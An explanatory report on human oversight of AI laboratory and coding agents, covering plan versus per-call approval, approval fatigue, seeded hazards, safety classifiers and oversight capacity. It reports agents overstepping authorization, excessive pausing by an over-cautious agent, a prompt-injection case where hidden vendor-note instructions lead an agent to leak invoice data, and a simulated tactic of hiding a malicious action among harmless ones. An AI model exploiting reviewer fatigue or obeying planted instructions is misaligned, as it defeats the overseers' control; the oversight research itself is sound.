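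Reviewing a plan is more like taking BioLP-bench than ProtocolQA, because before a run there is no failed result to explain and no list of answers to choose from. It is also harder in some ways, since people taking a test for mistakes expect to find one, while a reviewer can't assume the plan contains any. The gap between 79 and 38 percent doesn't measure the effect of the format alone, because the ProtocolQA baseline came from PhD-level scientists and the BioLP-bench baseline from graduate students, and the two groups may have had different amounts of time. Both tests also cover mistakes that ruin experiments, which are not necessarily the ones that injure people.

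Later results do not clearly show how much better models have become at this. Grok-4.1 Thinking scores 37 percent on LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* leaderboard and 79 percent on LLM Stats' *ProtocolQA* leaderboard, almost exactly the human scores, but it is the only model listed on either. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes another test, which measures how well models debug and optimize protocols. Benchling, a laboratory-software company, notes that scientists get a published protocol to work in their own laboratory through repeated trial and error, such as adjusting it for different instruments or swapping reagents. A plan that matches the literature may therefore still fail on a particular laboratory's equipment.

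Reviewers without practical experience cannot see some errors in a plan. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* includes a test of real mistakes in expert-written protocols that a reader can find only with tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain at the bench and rarely write down. A reviewer who has run the procedure is more likely to find such mistakes than one who hasn't but reads the plan more slowly.

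### Plans that look trustworthy

A convincing plan can also discourage people from looking for errors. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, in a simulated environment. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and converted each main step into one action. Three of the six plans contained flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

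Editing did not reliably improve the outcome. The agent completed 54 percent of tasks correctly when people only watched and 56 percent when they took part in both stages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants raised the average quality of the worst plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 or 2.4 out of 5, but they also lowered the quality of the good plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

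Editing also did not help people judge which plans to trust. In all four groups, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time. Half of the original plans were sound, so a person who trusted all of them would have done equally well. The pattern is clearest in the group that only watched. The trust figures below are derived from the scores that He and colleagues report.

| Task | Original plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
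|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Trusting the credit card plan was reasonable because it usually worked despite its flaw, but the currency plan never worked. It put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one action per step, so the agent always left one transaction out. A tutorial had explained this rule to the participants, yet nearly nine in ten trusted the plan. To notice the error, a person had to think about how the agent would convert the text instead of reading it as ordinary English. The same is true of "discard residues".

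The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. He and colleagues found that the agent failed 235 of the 717 tasks that had top-quality plans, mostly because it filled in wrong values or didn't produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer such errors. The participants were crowd workers, and a chemist reviewing a plan for their own laboratory knows more and has more at stake. Even so, chemists may be prone to the same overtrust. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* warns that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust unsafe output too much.

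Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed. It's plausible that people miss more errors in longer plans, but neither He and colleagues nor Panapitiya and colleagues varied a plan's length while keeping its errors the same, so their results can't show how quickly reviewers' performance falls with length. The evidence on length is better for models. In the PRISM tests, single models often dropped reagents or put steps in the wrong order when they wrote the long Cell Painting procedure, while a group of four agents with separate roles kept it consistent. Panapitiya told R&D World that language models also lose track of their original instructions as a conversation grows.

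### Making a long plan easier to check

Software can reorganize a plan so that the reviewer doesn't have to hold it all in memory. A materials and waste table, for example, lists everything that enters each container. For the oxidation screen, with the overfilled bottle from the earlier example included, part of it might look like this:

| Container | Capacity | What goes in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
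| Waste bottle 1 | 250 mL | Water wash, 15 mL in each of 20 calls | 300 mL |
| Waste bottle 2 | 250 mL | Solvent rinse, 15 mL (call 12); oxidant residue, 10 mL (call 63) | 25 mL |

Both hazards are now visible on two lines instead of 80. The software should build the table from the final code, because a table the agent writes from memory could repeat the agent's mistake. It should also start from a record of what the bottles already contain. The table still can't replace a chemist, because someone has to know that the two liquids in bottle 2 are incompatible. In the AutoLabs tests, the agent's output table flagged the missing density, but the engineer thought a non-expert might overlook the flag.

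If the laboratory has already validated a similar procedure, software can highlight what the agent changed. Suppose the agent reuses a validated 80-call screen and replaces one oxidant. The reviewer can concentrate on the three altered lines, but the change could also make an unaltered line dangerous. Call 63 still reads "dispense to waste 2", although the residue is now a different chemical. The software therefore also needs to highlight every later step that handles the changed material. *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* proposes a graph that links the dependent steps of a protocol, and such a graph could identify which steps to highlight.

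Earlier procedures can also improve the draft plan before anyone reviews it. Panapitiya and colleagues gave AutoLabs three similar past experiments as examples. In one configuration, the score for steps such as heating and stirring in the hardest experiment rose from 0.49 to 0.63, but R&D World reports that the examples made results worse in another configuration.

Simulation helps catch physical mistakes, which are hard to find by reading. Hsu and colleagues showed this by turning off PRISM's simulation and asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its own code for a two-plate run. The model found that both plates would end up in the plate reader at the same time, so it moved one to a transfer station. That plate then blocked the station, so the model moved it again and declared the code ready. But the code still pushed plates into closed machines and turned some the wrong way for the robot arm.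 With the simulation on, the virtual arm would have hit a closed lid, and the model would have received a message naming the objects that collided.

In the ordinary qPCR test, five of the six models needed these messages. The stronger ones fixed every instance of an error after seeing it once, while others fixed only the instance in the message and then hit the next one. Within three simulation runs, all of them produced code that the robots could physically carry out, so a reviewer who reads the code afterwards can spend little time on collisions and focus on the science and the hazards.

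PRISM's simulation can't detect those hazards because it doesn't model overflowing bottles, overheating vials or reactions between wastes. It also failed to flag the missing peel step, because a robot can put a sealed plate into a reader without hitting anything. A more detailed simulation could track volumes and catch the overflow in bottle 1, but to catch the reaction in bottle 2 it would need data on what the residue contains and which chemicals are incompatible with it. Unless the laboratory adds a separate hazard check, the person approving the plan has to supply that information. They also have to find out what was in the bottle before call 1.

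## What can a reviewer catch in a single instrument call, and what stays hidden?

A reviewer who approves instrument calls one at a time has more recent information than one who approved the plan hours earlier. By call 63 of the oxidation screen, the reactions have run and the waste bottles contain waste. The reviewer can look at a vial, read its temperature and refuse the next command.

The reviewer can also see the values the device will receive. If neither the plan nor the call gives a speed for the oxidant pump, the approval screen can look up the default and display it so the reviewer can question it.

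These advantages matter most just before a step that nobody can undo. In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, an agent measured how a dye's signal changed with concentration and judged the curve too poor to use. It discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration, and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a 2026 blog essay, notes that no person had any input. The team had designed the agent to work that way, and the dye was a harmless stand-in for a drug. If the plate had held scarce patient samples, a researcher would probably have wanted to decide whether to discard it.

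In a system at the University of Washington, a person makes that kind of decision. An agent monitors the fluorescence curve of a qPCR reaction and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent ends the reaction and cools the samples to 4 °C. The researcher couldn't have made this decision when approving a plan, because the curve didn't exist yet.

### Bubbles that no plan would show

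Both universities were testing the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting AI agents to laboratory and factory equipment. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia Research Campus and opened it to a first group of users in August 2026. Each device has a driver, software that accepts simple commands to read or set a value, such as a temperature. The driver also gives the agent a description of the device, including the safety limits it enforces.

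Another MHS test, at the biotechnology company Genentech, ran into a fault that would not have appeared in any plan. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was automating the BCA assay, which measures the total protein in a sample by a color change, and had to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a more viscous protein solution. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the tests by the IT company noze, reports that Claude settled on about 140 microliters per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which Genentech's experts considered reasonable.

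Viscous liquids easily form bubbles, which change the volume a pipette draws up and interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface. When bubbles caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. Researchers had to tell it that the problem was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. It did so for the rest of the run.

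The bubbles formed only once the liquid moved, so the plan could have listed a suitable well, volume and speed without revealing the problem. Someone approving each call could have intervened between the first error and the retry. But Genentech was testing automation, not approval, so the case doesn't show how often a reviewer would intervene.

The retry could easily have looked reasonable. Suppose the prompt reads "draw 50 µL from well B4 at 8 µL/s", a little slower than before, which is a normal response to a thick liquid. The error message may not help either. Tecan, which makes liquid-handling robots, explains that its software reports "Clot detected" when the measured liquid level differs from the expected one. Foam can cause the same mismatch by hiding the true surface, so a reviewer who trusts the message would look for a clot.

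The reviewer has to see the well, in person or through a camera, to recognize foam. In an MHS test at the company Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube, and the system sent a message proposing to spin them out in a centrifuge.

Software can check other aspects of the equipment before it involves a person. The Carnegie Mellon team deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The test was small and covered only faults the team had thought of in advance, which did not include bubbles.

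### A permitted call in a forbidden sequence

A reviewer who can see the equipment may still not know how it got into its present state. The prompt for call 63 might give exact values but read only "dispense 10 mL from vial 7 to waste 2 at 5 mL/min". It would be the same whether waste bottle 2 was empty or already held the solvent rinse from call 12. A camera might show clear liquid in the bottle, but not what the liquid is.

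*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem in office software. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and allows the agent to send files, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

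Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

Their proposed solution is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which records where each file came from. Whenever the agent writes a file, the software assumes that everything the agent used as input may have ended up in it. If the agent makes file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

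L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where L(z) is the set of all the sources behind z. The file report.csv therefore inherits the raw invoice rows as a source, whatever its name. Before a consequential action, the software compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

The same bookkeeping could update a waste bottle's list of contents during a run. If a chemist has poured something into the bottle by hand without recording it, the list should show the contents as "unknown". As with the materials and waste table, someone would still have to judge whether the liquids react.

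### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues then tested whether people make better decisions when they can see this history. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about an agent's requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Half of the requests were harmless and half violated the user's restrictions.

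The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. A second screen added the exact values. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of all earlier steps. The last screen contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and gave their combined consequence in a sentence or two above the buttons.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
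|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For call 63, the last screen might show: "Waste bottle 2 contains 15 mL of solvent rinse from call 12. This call would add 10 mL of oxidant residue." Like the screens in the study, it would describe the consequence without labeling it a violation, so a chemist would still have to know that these two liquids react.

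Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when reviewers saw the full log instead of the conventional prompt, and by another 8.3 points when the screen organized the same facts around their consequence.

After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate this second drop at 7.9 points, with a 95 percent credible interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The combined statement probably helps, but the results are also compatible with no effect or slight harm.

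People who saw more information also refused more of the harmless requests. With the combined statement they refused 14.2 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the conventional prompt. At the higher rate, a reviewer would refuse about 11 of the 79 harmless calls in the oxidation screen. A chemist who expects nearly every call to be harmless would presumably refuse fewer, but might miss more of the dangerous ones.

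People who used the best screen still approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 7 of 40 local ones. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30, as many as with the log. These groups are small, but a sentence or two may be too little to explain such a chain. In a laboratory, for example, a robot might rinse an oxidant into a vial, empty the vial through a shared tube and later flush the tube into a waste bottle.

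The percentages may be quite different for professional reviewers in a laboratory. A chemist knows more about the work than a volunteer knows about an invented office task, but might go weeks without seeing a dangerous call and gradually stop paying attention. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements, which real software can't guarantee. In a test without volunteers, the software behind the ledger detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 51 when some of its records were missing. Laboratory records have gaps too, because people top up, empty and swap bottles by hand. If the software missed one of these changes, the screen could wrongly show bottle 2 as empty, with no warning, which might be worse than showing nothing. Hossain and colleagues therefore want the screen to show where records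 are missing, and they call for a study of whether reviewers notice false statements.

### One approval for hundreds of movements

Action-level approval also depends on what counts as one action. An agent using MHS can send a driver a single command. For long tasks, or tasks too fast for the model to reason about at every step, it can write commands for several devices into a code file. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera to learn how the laser responded. It then wrote a script to align the laser, and Anthropic reports that the whole process could "run as a single command".

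A short script that draws up liquid, moves, dispenses and rinses the tip for every well of a 96-well plate issues 384 device commands. The reviewer gets 384 approval requests if the agent submits the commands separately, but only one if it submits the script as a file, and that request may show only the file's name.

A script may also do different things each time it runs. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes a script that Claude wrote for the company's quantum-computing lasers, which must hold an extremely precise frequency. When something disturbs a laser, the script reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and selects a way to recover. A reviewer who approves the script approves all of these responses, including those it won't use in that run.

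Approving a script is more like approving a small plan than a single instrument call, and the reviewer has to read the code to know what it does. The approval should apply only to the version the reviewer read, so if the agent edits the file afterwards, the software should require a new approval.

The drivers' limits still apply while a script runs. QuEra explains that MHS enforces them at the hardware interface, independently of the model, so a script cannot push a device outside its permitted range. However, a driver that limits a waste pump's speed cannot check what is in bottle 2.

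Programmers already encounter approval prompts that don't show what a command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of these reports, uninformative approval prompts contributed to the problem. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

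Zhong and colleagues also show a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for approval to run a dense line of shell code that would replace one word in a file. The prompt included an option to skip future approvals of the editing command inside that line. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. Most people who approve a misleading prompt without harm never write a report, so these counts don't measure how often prompts are misleading.

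The rules for when to ask for approval can have the same weakness. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's wording and missed its effect. A filter that blocks "rm", a common command for deleting files, doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same file. Similarly, a laboratory that requires approval for every "dispense" command could miss a "wash" command that empties a tube into bottle 2.

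Even a command to read a value can have a physical effect. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a measurement may use up material or expose a specimen. The EOS agent runs its read-only tools without asking for approval, which is safe only if those tools never start such a measurement.

Zhong and colleagues propose attaching the rule to the file instead of the command, so that it applies however the agent tries to reach the file. The laboratory equivalent would be a rule for waste bottle 2 that the control software checks before every addition, including those in the middle of a script. Their filesystem also keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, but there is no equivalent safeguard for liquids once they are mixed.

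### When waiting does the damage

An experiment may continue while the agent waits for a human decision. At the 33-second median for the combined-consequence screen, 80 decisions would take about 44 minutes. They might well take longer, because the workflows in that study had at most 12 steps, whereas a reviewer at call 63 would have 62 earlier calls to consider.

Suppose the agent starts all 24 reactions in the oxidation screen together and plans to stop them after an hour by adding thiosulfate. If a person spends 33 seconds approving each thiosulfate addition, the last reaction runs almost 13 minutes longer than the first. An oxidant near the end of the list could look better only because it had more time to react. Each call is correct and the reviewer is right to approve it, but the delays between calls spoil the comparison.

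The BCA assay that Genentech automated is also time-sensitive. Andrew Alliance, which makes a pipetting robot, describes the assay's color formation as "not an endpoint reaction". The color keeps developing, so a delay before the reading can change the result. Reference samples on the same plate can compensate for the delay if every well waits equally long, but not if the agent stops for approval halfway through adding the reagent.

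Waiting for approval can do more harm to living cells. To move cells that grow attached to a dish, a robot may add trypsin, an enzyme that loosens them, and a few minutes later add a liquid that stops the enzyme. If the second call has to wait for a reviewer who is at lunch, the trypsin keeps working and can damage or kill the cells.

Pausing for approval can be dangerous too, for example if a reaction is giving off heat and the next call would turn on the cooling. An approval request should therefore include what the equipment will do during the wait. The laboratory also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the University of Washington agent gets no reply, the qPCR machine could keep cycling or stop, and either might be wrong.

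A reviewer can avoid some of these delays by approving the time-critical calls together before the first one starts. The robot can then add the trypsin, and later the liquid that stops it, without waiting for approval in between. But the reviewer then has to consider how the calls affect one another.

Even one quick decision can be too slow. QuEra's script restores the laser in 0.9 to 5.4 seconds after the easier disturbances and in about 10 to 14 seconds after the hardest. The median decision with the conventional prompt took 16.3 seconds, longer than any of these repairs.

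During QuEra's tests, noze reports, Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments sat paused all night. QuEra's team said it preferred an overly cautious agent to one that was not cautious enough. That preference is reasonable for a laser, where a pause loses only working time, but cells left in trypsin overnight would die.

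## How soon do reviewers stop reading what they approve?

A chemist who must approve all 80 calls of the oxidation screen might read the first ten closely but approve the last ten without reading them. This rubber-stamping leaves the same record as careful review, so a laboratory may not notice when it begins.

Reviewers may rubber-stamp requests because they are tired of them, no longer expect a hazard, trust an agent that is usually right, or are in a hurry. These reasons often occur together but need different remedies. For example, fewer requests would help a tired reviewer, but a well-rested chemist who sees one dangerous plan a year could still miss it.

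### One dangerous command per session

The most direct evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's programming agent, which used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic was about to hand most of these decisions to a classifier, a program that labels each command as safe or risky, and wanted to know whether people did the job better.

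Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Such a command is a seeded hazard, a known dangerous step added to a review as a test and never executed.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well in long and short sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers rejected six that the classifier had allowed, and both missed 110.

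The drop from 17 to 5 percent looks like approval fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so people who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

The 17 percent is more surprising than the drop. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Some may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, but fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure.

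These numbers don't transfer directly to a laboratory. The testers were not guarding their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A chemist standing next to the reaction has much more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The command they saw was also obviously dangerous, whereas a laboratory command such as "Dispense to waste 2" looks harmless even to someone who reads every word.

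Anthropic both designed the test and sells the product, and the result supports a new default that lets customers leave the agent running for longer. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less favorable result from real work. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The post describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

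Real use also seems to favor the classifier, though less clearly. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety software had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

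The classifier's 89 percent is even harder to apply to chemistry than the testers' 13.6 percent. Its rules cover actions such as deleting files, leaking data and using borrowed passwords, and no one tested whether it can judge if two wastes react. As Anthropic first described it, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results that come back, so that instructions planted in a web page can't affect its decisions. In a laboratory, the same design would hide temperature readings and camera images from the classifier.

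### When hazards are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs even when there is no time limit. In the classic experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in a simulated baggage screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

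Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

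Of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic, all six readers found seven in the later session, so those cancers were clearly visible to experts. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

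In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well observers could tell targets from everything else, but it greatly increased how much evidence they required before reporting a target. The effect did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

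Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. In a laboratory, a reviewer whose mind wanders may need shorter sessions, while one who demands too much evidence before flagging a hazard may look straight at it and decide it's probably fine.

Approving a procedure differs from searching an image, but the hazards are just as rare. If every 80-call screen contained one dangerous call, 1.25 percent of the requests would be dangerous, and the actual rate should be lower because most screens should contain none. A chemist who notices something odd about call 63 may assume it means nothing after seeing hundreds of harmless calls.

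Feedback may make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when observers learned after each image whether they had been right. Similarly, each approved laboratory run that ends without an accident seems to confirm that the reviewer was right. The comparison is loose because a run may take hours and some harm never becomes visible.

The prevalence effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states in its title that planted test cases, or "catch trials", did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Planted hazards can therefore measure how well a laboratory's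 reviewers perform, but may not improve their performance.

### When the machine is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Unlike the prevalence effect, it requires a machine that gives advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

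| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The AI product didn't exist, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a usable product's should be, which gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious.

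A laboratory plan also gives reviewers a suggested answer before they have formed an opinion. A chemist who decides where the residues should go before opening the plan can compare it with their own answer, but one who starts with the plan will probably ask only whether it looks reasonable. A note that the plan passed simulation may increase the reviewer's trust, even if the simulation checked only for collisions.

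As an agent improves, its hazardous proposals become rarer and reviewers have more reason to trust it. Both changes make a reviewer more likely to miss the next hazard, the first through the prevalence effect and the second through automation bias. A better agent can still be safer overall because it proposes fewer hazards, but the laboratory can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of them as before.

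### When the work has to keep moving

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests from programming agents. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third of the 107 also said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and people may not notice, or may not like to admit, that they have stopped reading.

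The interviews suggest why reviewers stop reading. One person said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast tool. A third said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read anything, then tested the result and shipped it.

Attention was higher for some requests. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they check requests more carefully when these would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if the dangerous requests look unusual, but it would not help with call 63, which looks like every other "dispense" command.

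Many people avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Staff at a laboratory that requires approval for every call are likely to look for similar ways to avoid the requests, particularly if someone has to stay late to approve them.

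The timing of requests adds to the pressure on reviewers. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. In a laboratory, the experiment may also impose a deadline. A reviewer who knows that cells are sitting in trypsin has good reason to approve the next step quickly, with little time to think about it.

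Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. If a chemist approves 500 "dispense" calls without reading them, software that learns from past approvals when to stop asking could treat those approvals as a preference not to be asked.

### Can asking more often be less safe?

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking for approval more often can weaken oversight. If every routine request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, less remains for the dangerous ones. An agent that asks 500 times a day could therefore get more dangerous actions approved than one that asks five times.

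The argument rests on a simple model. Software gives each proposed action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person, while the rest run automatically. The person's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every hazard visible in the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th. At call 63 of the oxidation screen, this reviewer would have a 24 percent chance of catching a visible hazard. With a capacity of 50, the chance would be 74 percent.

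Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files. An intermediate threshold gave the best result, because a low one sends nearly everything to the reviewer, who tires, while a high one lets more dangerous actions run without review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send to a person | Dangerous actions that got through at the best share | Dangerous actions that got through when a person reviewed everything |
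|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25 and a policy that sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40 percent chance of approval.

No people reviewed anything in these simulations. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says the main result follows from that assumption. Other parts of the work measured language models' judgments rather than human fatigue. A language model scored the less obvious actions for risk, and three simulated reviewers, also language models, judged which actions were safe. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Overall agreement among the three reviewers was 0.52 on a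 scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Turan's own labels were the reference for which actions counted as dangerous.

The best shares in the table also depend on an unusual set of actions. Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125, about two-thirds, were labeled dangerous. As expected, the best policy sent roughly that share to a person. In a laboratory where almost every call is harmless, the best share could be far lower.

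The tests with real people only partly fit the model. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, as the model predicts. But in the model a fresh reviewer catches everything, while the testers caught about 17 percent even early on. Shorter sessions alone would therefore not be enough for reviewers like them.

Asking less often also helps only if the software drops the right requests. If it gives "dispense to waste 2" a low risk score, call 63 will run without review, however alert the chemist is. Turan's argument is a good reason to filter out requests known to be harmless, such as reading a thermometer, but a much weaker reason to trust a filter with mixtures whose risks it can't assess.

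Human-written rules can fail in a similar way. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who set their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or those who relied on an automated review. They set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

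### Do whole plans get more attention?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3 percent of single permission requests and 39 percent of plans. The difference suggests that people engage more with plans than with one-line commands, since it would be hard to reject so many plans without reading at least part of them.

However, the 39 percent rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. A programmer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, takes too many steps or isn't what they had in mind. For many users, rejecting a plan is probably the normal way to ask for changes. Nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were dangerous or how many dangerous plans the users approved. A chemist could likewise reject four plans in ten over the choice of oxidant without ever asking about the waste.

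The 3 percent rejection rate is equally ambiguous. It doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because a perfect reviewer of the oxidation screen would reject only one call in 80, or 1.25 percent. The seeded commands are better evidence, because every reviewer should have rejected them. Anthropic reports no such test for plans.

Plan-level approval reduces the number of decisions for each screen from 80 to one. If a laboratory runs one screen a day, its reviewer has little reason to tire of requests. But robots make it easy to run more. At 40 screens a day, the reviewer has to make 40 decisions, each on a plan of 80 calls. Even at three minutes per plan, the reading would take two hours. If the plans differ only in an oxidant or a temperature, the reviewer may soon check only that each one looks like the one before.

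Alerts shown to primary care clinicians are partly comparable to an AI agent's requests for approval. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Software had shown these to 112 clinicians at community health centers in and around New York City. Accepting an alert means acting on it, so a tired clinician accepts fewer, whereas a tired reviewer of an agent approves more.

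Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They also became 10 percent less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. They accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts, although many of these may have been safe to ignore.

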